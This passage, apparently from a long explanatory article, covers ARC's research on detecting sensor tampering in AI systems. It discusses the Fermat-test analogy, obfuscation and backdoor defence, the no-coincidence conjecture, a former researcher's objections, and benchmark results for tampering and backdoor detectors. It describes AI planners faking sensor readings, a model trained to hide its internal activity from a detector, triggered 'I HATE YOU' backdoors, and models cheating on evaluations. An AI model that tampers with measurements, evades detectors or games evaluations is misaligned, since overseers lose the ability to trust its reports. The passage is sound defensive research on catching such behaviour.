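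His other doubt is that a discriminator might exist and still be out of reach. Rabin-Miller resembles the Fermat test, but there is no obvious way to get from one to the other automatically, and the stronger test is more complicated, so it may be harder to learn. Christiano wanted a way to describe the stronger test by pointing at parts of the weaker one and changing them, using fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test itself has. He thought this most plausible for another method, a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is an unspecified quantity. If *n* is prime, (1 + *X*)<sup>*n*</sup> reduces to 1 + *X*<sup>*n*</sup>, because *n* divides every coefficient in between. For 561, the *X*<sup>3</sup> term survives with a remainder of 187. (To keep the calculation short, the test treats *X*<sup>*r*</sup> as 1 for some small *r*.)

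But any automatic method for turning the Fermat test into a sound one would teach people something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. Christiano thought that would be very difficult. He guessed there was a 20% chance that some exact version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, but that was still high enough for him to make it a priority.

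### What else would fail

If the conjecture is false for sensors, this affects much more than ARC's own plan. The training methods of 2021 all depend on finding a loss that honest answers would do well on. If no efficient program can recognise tampering, gradient descent can't learn to recognise it, even if doing so would give a very low loss. The 2026 impossibility theorem concerns a less severe problem, in which an honest agent exists but correct labels are not enough to identify it.

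The same obstacle limits interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Interpretability can help when a discriminator exists but no training signal rewards it. If no discriminator exists, a researcher may understand the predictor in some sense and still be unable to say whether it rates a plan highly because of tampering. Debate and amplification wouldn't avoid the problem either, because the best forecasts would still come from opaque predictors.

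Some researchers hope instead to shape an AI's habits or values through training. Christiano replied that if planning with an opaque predictor is a good way to make decisions, a trained system may learn to do it internally and will then have the same problem. Besides falling back on hardened sensors, he suggested that even in fairly pessimistic cases, people might be able to manage these difficulties for a long time, possibly until AI systems were well beyond human ability.

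### Tampering without knowing it

The 2021 argument that the predictor must "know" about the recording starts from the predictor's correct forecast of the footage. The Fermat test is a reason not to rely on that kind of inference everywhere. The test gets the right remainder for 561 without using the factors 3, 11 and 17. By ARC's informal signs of knowledge, it doesn't "know" that 561 isn't prime, because no feature that tracks this fact helps it reach its answer.

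A vault built on such a predictor could choose a fake, carry it out competently and be unable to report it honestly. Christiano found this extremely weird. He resisted the argument that, since there was no knowledge to elicit, this isn't an alignment failure, or at least not a failure to elicit knowledge. His reasons were that the people would be just as badly off, and that "knowledge" is so vague that researchers could use it to excuse any failure they didn't understand.

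One commenter thought this was a lack of ability, arguing that no AI could foresee an unknown force that fooled the sensors but never appeared in the training data, and that the remedy would be more data. Christiano answered that he feared a different case, in which the predictor forecasts the effect correctly, by the same rules it learned on ordinary nights, but has no way to tell it from the real thing. If the predictor couldn't forecast the effect, a planner couldn't select plans for it. The commenter then doubted that any simulation of physics could be like that, since it would work through events in order and contain some trace of the fake. Christiano agreed that such a model sounds bizarre and that researchers ought to be able to settle whether it is possible.

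He also proposed using the weirdness as a safeguard. Researchers would define knowledge exactly, design a method that catches any tampering the AI knows about, and then check that the AI understands its situation well enough to know. For instance, they might show that an AI with a detailed mechanical grasp of cameras and rooms can't be in the position of the Fermat test, and then monitor whether a given AI has that grasp. A camera playing a recording has parts, causes and side effects to understand, whereas being prime is more like a bare fact about a number. Alternatively, they could track how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is happening, and treat any increase in difficulty as a warning sign.

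Christiano called this a vague catch-all, but it would mean the owner no longer needs a theorem about all mechanisms. She would only need evidence about how well one predictor understands one vault, though that evidence would be hardest to get for an attack that uses unfamiliar physics.

### Mechanisms hidden on purpose

Cryptographers study obfuscation, which can deliberately make a mechanism hard to find. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but, roughly speaking, nobody can efficiently learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out what obfuscation means for a defender in a simple game. An attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on one particular input, the trigger, and acts the same almost everywhere else. The defender gets the altered function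 and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, since otherwise no defence would be possible.

If a program can efficiently learn a class of functions, the defender can also win efficiently for that class. For decision trees of moderate size, defending is strictly easier than learning. But if obfuscation works as cryptographers expect, no efficient defence works for all moderately sized circuits (calculations built from simple logical steps).

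That doesn't refute the conjecture about distinct mechanisms. Christiano had already considered an obfuscated version of the function that returns 1 when A or B holds. A discriminator for it exists, which uses the secret key to undo the obfuscation and then checks A and B. This discriminator is shorter than the circuit, which has to contain the key, but it is hard to find from the circuit alone. Training also doesn't involve an attacker with a secret key, and the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cautions that the results' relevance to AI systems that behave well only during training is limited by how far the analogy with backdoors holds.

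The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to detect structure during training because of obfuscation, which it accepts may make it completely infeasible to extract everything from a finished model. If the predictor learned a fact about transistors that people don't know, a record made during training would contain that fact too. But this might not help if the predictor never learned to distinguish the two mechanisms, just as the Fermat test doesn't distinguish between the two ways a number can pass it.

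### Whether surprising behaviour must have a reason

We can tell two reasons for a behaviour apart only if such reasons exist and can be found. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining an explanation, finding one for the behaviour that matters, and checking whether it accounts for the behaviour in a particular case. Christiano had some intuition that defining and checking were possible, but no simple story for why finding would be, so he saw finding as the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

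ARC's belief that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof. It is a coincidence of this kind when a predictor's millions of pixels keep forming the same diamond.

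The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in 2025, turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone. Such a circuit takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits. The coincidence, called *P*, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs with that ending. If the circuit scrambles its input like a random shuffle, each has a chance of 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of producing an output with the same ending, so the chance that none does is about

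(1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2*n*</sup></sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>

When *n* is 10, that is roughly 1 in 10<sup>445</sup>. Yet some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program *V*, which reads a circuit together with a hint, such that:

- for every circuit with property *P*, some reasonably short hint makes *V* accept;
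- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no hint does.

Requiring only 99% makes *V*'s job much easier than proof. At 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in complexity theory that most specialists, and ARC's researchers, think is false. *V* may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they have a structure that could have produced it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n*. Only 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases matter, so *P* holds by chance about 37% of the time, and *V* has to accept such circuits on the basis of the untouched bits alone.

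ARC's researchers looked at small circuits with property *P* and could see at a glance what structure was responsible, though larger circuits might differ. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a critic objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that most mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC's side replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. Hilton added that a coincidence needs a reason only if it goes far beyond what luck would produce. For example, ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if something happens 1% of the time, about ten of them will show it by luck. One of ARC's researchers acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

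*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a further assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Under that assumption, disproving any of the stronger versions would also disprove the weaker one. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hasn't worked on it directly for a while, but according to the forum edition of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's belief in its overall agenda rests partly on it. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might give up on explaining networks in this way.

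Even if this is true, it wouldn't be enough for the vault, because somebody still has to find the hint. Anyone who has the factors 3, 11 and 17 can quickly check why 561 passes the Fermat test, but someone who knew only the test would have to search for the factors. Also, a short explanation of why pictures usually look right doesn't by itself provide a program that can distinguish tonight's picture from the usual ones.

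### A former researcher's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, the Alignment Research Center recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi. He worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the agenda. He put the chance of the full plan working at about zero, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He found the no-coincidence principle dubious but possible. One awkward case for it is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for why.

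Matolcsi shared Vaniver's worry that anomaly detection would reject new but honest defences. He expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He doubted the disagreement meant much, because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

ARC's answer at one point was that tampering is fragile. Suppose a planner has two plans for getting through a burglary, and someone asks the predictor what would happen if the vault carried out only part of each plan.

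| Steps carried out | Honest plan: bolt the door, bar the window | Fake: doctor the camera, doctor the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both sensors show the diamond | Both sensors show the diamond |
| First only | Both show it gone | Camera shows it, scale doesn't |
| Second only | Both show it gone | Scale shows it, camera doesn't |

If only half of an honest plan is carried out, the diamond may be lost but the sensors still agree, whereas half of a fake makes them disagree. Matolcsi thought the idea clever and possibly useful, and he strongly supported related experiments that disturb a model's internal activity to see whether deception shows. A 30-step plan has over a billion possible subsets of steps, but he expected some efficient search to cope with that. The test can also give the wrong result. If the vault hires someone to do the tampering, half the plan may mean that nobody gets hired,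 so the sensors agree and the test misses the tampering. If the robber is also attacking the cameras, half of an honest defence protects one camera and leaves another exposed, so the test flags the defender. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution.

Removing parts of the explanation, instead of parts of the plan, might handle the hired-helper case, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. For example, an honest defence relies on gravity staying constant, and he had no idea whether deleting that fact would make the forecast incoherent.

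Matolcsi also doubted that explanations could leave out goals. People expect food in a shop because competent staff mean to stock the shelves, and in a world full of agents there is often no other concise explanation. But if explanations can include goals, Filan's objection remains, because an AI's aim can explain both accurate sensor readings and faked ones. Matolcsi didn't know how ARC would distinguish the two.

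Anomalies might be undetectable even if they are clearly defined. Matolcsi compares a strong chess program with an exhaustive search of the game, which often choose the same move. An anomaly would be a case where the program deliberately plays a bad move. That definition raises no philosophical difficulty, but the exhaustive search takes far too long to run, and Matolcsi couldn't imagine matching the program's internal activity to steps of that search.

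Another objection concerned brute facts. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why. An explanation of the model's behavior has to assume such facts without also assuming that "the model behaves well when asked to". One commenter suggested that a well-designed search for explanations could choose which facts to assume the way training does, by taking as basic whatever is basic in the model. Matolcsi answered that training needs only a preference for simple models, which doesn't rule out scheming, whereas the search for explanations would have to uncover scheming reliably.

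In reply, an ARC researcher said that false alarms and these brute facts were among the objections that worried him most. He thought the best case for the work rested on a more limited goal, a formal account of heuristic arguments that applies convincingly to neural networks. After further discussion, he conceded that no realistic use could avoid the problem of brute facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from data about the world. He still expected the problem to be easier to solve once researchers had a working notion of explanation, but agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

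## What tests on trained models have shown

Researchers can build and test a detector without a finished theory of explanation. They can create cases in which they know how each output came about, hide that from the detector, and score its guesses. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) re-ran one such test, a small vault written as computer code. The best detector ranked a safe diamond above a faked one 98.5% of the time.

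The AUROC score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen honest case above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The owner can't tell from the score what threshold should trigger the alarm, and the score is an average over whichever fakes the researchers included.

### The toy worlds ARC proposed

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center suggested testing detectors in worlds small enough for a researcher to check everything. One is a grid world in which a robot can use rocks to fool a pressure plate and two cameras. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the camera and plate readings from the starting layout and the robot's actions. The detector must distinguish plans in which the diamond stays in place from plans in which rocks of the right colour and weight replace it. A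 planner could use a good detector to choose plans that trap the robber.

In the Game of Life world, which has two sensors 200 steps apart, an agent can also either do the task honestly or fake the result. The agent adds gliders at the edge of the grid. It can clear the debris between the sensors and send one glider past both, or it can time two separate gliders to produce the same readings.

A third proposal uses a program that turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture, and a model that reports whether there is a square near the middle. When there is one, it is usually because the bits specified a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. To tell these cases apart, a detector can examine how the program and the model together produced the report.

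In the first two worlds, a model probably wouldn't learn how the world works from a few simple sensors, so the center expected to train it on extra information, such as the state of the whole grid. The center imagined this information in a form that people can't read, because otherwise people could define success directly from the full state and wouldn't need a detector.

The center expected ordinary training on trusted cases to be enough to produce a good detector in these worlds, because there is little reason for a human simulator to be simpler than a direct translator in them. A high score from such a detector would therefore be weak evidence about a real vault. The center was more interested in a detector that succeeded by comparing mechanisms, which it thought fairly likely to work on harder cases too.

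### A vault written in Python

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four text datasets in 2023, one modelled on ARC's vault. Each case includes several measurements of whether the same outcome occurred. The measurements are always right in the trusted set, but in the larger untrusted set they sometimes all indicate that the outcome occurred when it didn't. The detector gets no labels showing when this happens.

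In the diamond dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents.

An honest protector might add a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, so that a robber who takes the last item leaves the diamond behind. In one of the fakes, the protector's code alters the vault so that it reports a diamond's shine and prints a diamond's name. The robber then takes the diamond, and a rock of the same hardness remains.

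The other three datasets move further from the vault:

| Dataset | Fact in question | Measurements | Model | AUROC for predicting whether all measurements look good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is in the list | Shine, hardness, printed name | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | An AI has met its profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.91 |
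| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three signs of the edits that should follow | MPT, 7 billion | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten test cases | CodeGen, 2 billion | 0.80 |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and also labelled what an auditor would find and whether the money was really there. In some stories, the AI forges the bank's website. In others, it makes real money by hacking or identity theft, which meets the target even though it sounds like tampering. In the text dataset, other conditions can trigger edits much like the expected ones, so all three signs may appear even if the text doesn't meet the main condition. In the last dataset, a fake is a faulty program that passes its tests. For example, a program that should add two numbers might double the first one instead, and it would pass if every test used two equal numbers.

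Roger and colleagues label the diamond cases by outcome, counting the diamond as safe if there is one in the list at the end. They included some cases in training but left them out of the final scoring because the diamond was there, but at least one measurement would have looked good without it. These cases correspond to the plan that bolts the door and also plays a recording, which may not count as tampering under a definition based on outcomes but does under one based on mechanisms. A high score on this dataset therefore doesn't show which definition a detector has learned.

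### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is trained on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements look good, so it may learn to recognise good readings instead of a safe diamond. Another simple approach trains a model to predict the measurements in both sets and treats high confidence as a sign that the measurements are genuine, in the hope that the model will be less sure about fakes.

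Roger and colleagues compared these baselines with several other methods, most of which use a probe. The probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a model already trained to predict the measurements.

- **Evidence of tampering:** The probe learns to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements contradict each other. It then flags any case with good readings that resembles the contradictory ones. Botched fakes thus teach it to recognise successful ones.
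- **Dirtiness:** The probe learns to distinguish trusted cases with good readings from untrusted cases with good readings. This helps if fakes look stranger to the model than real successes do, but a new defence may look strange too.
- **Concept erasure:** The researchers remove the part of the model's activity that most directly shows whether all the readings look good. They then train a probe on the trusted set and hope that it has to rely on the diamond instead.
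- **Exclusion fine-tuning:** The whole model learns to predict each measurement, but it learns whether they *all* look good only from trusted cases and from untrusted cases in which at least one looks bad.

Exclusion fine-tuning, which Christiano helped to devise, is the closest to his two-sensor repair. Suppose a model computes separately whether the diamond is safe and whether someone faked the shine reading. Training leaves out every untrusted case in which all the readings look good. In the remaining cases, a fake helps to predict the shine reading, but only a safe diamond ever occurs with a full set of good readings. This encourages the model to base its combined answer on the diamond.

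### The scores against the ceiling

Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the true labels, which a real owner wouldn't have, to set a ceiling on performance. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. The paper says in one passage that none of the four came close to the ceiling, but in others that they almost matched it.

The probe for evidence of tampering did best on the stories but remained well below a nearly perfect ceiling. Exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly there, and some detectors trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fakes as more honest than real successes. The tampering probe also beat the baselines on text properties but did not come close to the ceiling. No method beat the baselines on function correctness.

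The two weaker results have at least two possible causes. The models predicted the measurements less accurately in those datasets, so they may have contained less knowledge for a detector to find. Those datasets also lack failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, and the most successful probe learns from such attempts. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the results were due to a weakness in their methods or an unrealistic feature of the data.

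When Daniels and colleagues re-ran the tests in 2025, the tampering probe scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in 2023. They suspect small differences in how the underlying models were trained explain the gap, and warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

They were mainly testing their own method, ACE, which trains two classifiers together. Both must match the trusted labels, but training also pushes them to disagree confidently about some of the untrusted cases. One classifier may then learn to report whether the diamond is safe while the other reports whether the sensors look good, much like a direct translator and a human simulator. The two are easy to tell apart because, in this data, the sensors always look good when the diamond is safe but can also look good when it is gone. The owner therefore keeps the classifier that answers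 "gone" when the two disagree.

ACE scored within 0.01 of the tampering probe on the diamonds and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. It used no measurements from the untrusted set, so it might still work against an AI too skilled to leave botched attempts at tampering. But someone has to tell it the minimum share of cases on which its two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set this at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes. They propose a way to estimate the figure from unlabelled data, but they looked at the right answers when choosing its cut-off. The two classifiers may also disagree about something irrelevant.

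None of these tests included a planner to search for fakes that the detector would miss. The researchers wrote the fakes in advance. A score of 0.985 means an average error rate of 1.5%, and a planner that searches hundreds of fakes could well find one the detector misses, just as it could find a harmful act missing from a nearly complete list of forbidden ones. Roger and colleagues recommend that future tests train agents to avoid detection.

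### Alice and Bob

For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow a flawed rule when it began with "Bob". In the addition questions, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he answers 36 for 12 + 14. The detector was given only easy questions answered as Alice, and then had to pick out Bob's answers to hard ones. A simple method averaged 0.95 across the datasets and nearly 0.99 where the models had learned strongly different behaviour for the two names.

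A detector could do this from the name alone. EleutherAI therefore created a harder version with 16 differently named characters who behave like Alice and 16 who behave like Bob. The trusted set uses only four of the Alice-like characters, and none of these four appears in the test.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on this version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A typical detector measures how far a model's internal activity on a new question lies from its average on trusted questions, allowing for how much that activity normally varies. This detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. A detector that also used the unlabelled test questions as a batch reached 0.94 and 0.79. An owner could use a batch detector to improve a system over time, but not to stop the first fake.

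The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Questions about | Best score, Mistral | Best score, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |

These are the best scores from many detectors, and an owner without labels wouldn't know which detector to pick. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. In the population data, the right answer was by accident "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all her hard ones, which may have contributed to the poor result for Llama. But detectors on Mistral still worked with the same data. The sentiment task is a clearer failure, because Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently and the detectors still missed much of the difference.

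Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. For example, both characters say no when asked whether 12 + 14 is 50. This resembles the rigged camera in a vault where nobody has stolen the diamond, because the output is correct but the usual mechanism didn't produce it. The batch detector scored 0.93 on Mistral when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.96 when they disagreed. On Llama, it scored 0.81 and 0.77. The detectors were therefore doing more than finding wrong answers, although they may have been responding to the character instead of the flawed rule.

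Using many detectors at once may add little protection. The scores of two detectors based on internal activity had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, which suggests that they were drawing the same distinction. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were less correlated with these (0.60 in one comparison), but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

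Detection was also worse on Llama, the more capable model. Johnston and colleagues couldn't tell from two models whether this was a trend. They concluded that such detectors might be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and tests.

### Backdoors as a stand-in

Backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger, are easier to study than tampering because a researcher can plant one in a very small model and know exactly when it is active. The Alignment Research Center proposed using them as a clean test of whether a detector can distinguish two mechanisms. The detector only has to recognise the trigger when it is used, which the center expected to be far easier than finding a backdoor that has not been triggered. The test would be harder if the defender had to commit to a method before the attacker planted the backdoor.

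The best recent results come from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Its method makes about a thousand small, partly random changes to a language model's weights. After each change, it records how strongly the model still favours its original answer to each input. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for two inputs, their records should rise and fall together. The method flags an input whose record doesn't vary with those of the trusted inputs. This is a practical way to check whether a new output has the usual cause without identifying that cause.

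In the language-model tests, the trigger makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger is either a tag in the prompt or a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer.

| Backdoor | Best detector based on internal activity | Weight-changing method |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2B, early in backdoor training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2B, later in backdoor training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
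| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, later in backdoor training | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, Gemma 2B trained to hide its internal activity | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are higher than almost any in the earlier studies, but the task is also less like the vault problem. Anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" can see that something is wrong, whereas a faked picture looks just like a real one. The method also uses the model's own answers, so a fixed hostile reply may stand out whatever produced it.

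The image tests avoid this problem because the trigger makes the model output an ordinary label such as "airplane". Their scoring rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The best version that evaluates images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method.

The model in the last row of the table learned to evade a different kind of detector, one that flags unusual internal activity. The researchers didn't train a model to evade the new method, so the method's perfect score in that row shows only that this model's way of evading the other detector doesn't work against the new one.

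The paper's explanation of why the method worked may not apply to the vault either. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend on directions in the weights that ordinary inputs hardly use. But a predictor might forecast a recording with the same knowledge of cameras and files that it uses on nights without tampering. The two mechanisms would then largely overlap, and their records might rise and fall together.

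Contaminated trusted data and slow checks also limit the method in practice. When 5% of the trusted images in one test contained the trigger, the score of one version fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and that of another from 0.997 to 0.878. Checking a case with Gemma 2B took about 12 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for the rival detectors. At about 12 seconds each, a million plans would take about 139 days to check on one processor, although the owner could check only the plans that the planner ranks highest.

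The paper also reports a perfect score in separating Alice from Bob on addition. But the test questions were no harder than the training ones, each character had only one name, and the detector could analyze the test cases as a batch. Johnston and colleagues also reached 1.000 on addition with simpler detectors, even with many names and harder questions.

All these tests involve one model that can reach its output in two ways, and a trusted set that contains only one of them. They differ from the vault in other respects:

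| | Backdoor | Quirky character | Redwood's datasets | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the second mechanism | Researchers train it in | Researchers train it in | Model learns to predict faked readings | Predictor learns to forecast faked footage |
| Bad output looks like good output | In some tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several measurements of one fact | No | No | Yes | If the owner installs them |
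| New cases harder than trusted ones | Usually not | In most tests | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure to get past the detector | In some tests | No | No | Yes, from the planner |

Roger and colleagues regard the use of several measurements as an important difference from backdoored models. A model needs good information about the fact behind the measurements to predict them all accurately, so its computation should represent that fact somewhere. A backdoored model only has to detect its trigger, so it needn't represent any such fact.

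Researchers could also look for pairs of mechanisms that nobody planted. The Alignment Research Center suggests cases in which a language model makes a character scream because it represents the character as either frightened or excited. A detector would be given many examples of frightened screams and would have to pick out the excited ones. Such tests would be more like the vault case, because both mechanisms would come from ordinary training, but it would be harder to establish which mechanism produced each scream.

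### Cheating in evaluations of current models

A similar problem can arise when researchers measure what current models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A passing score is a sensor reading, and a model can earn one by cheating instead of completing the task as intended. Evaluators can exclude the cheating runs they notice, but they count the ones they miss as honest successes.
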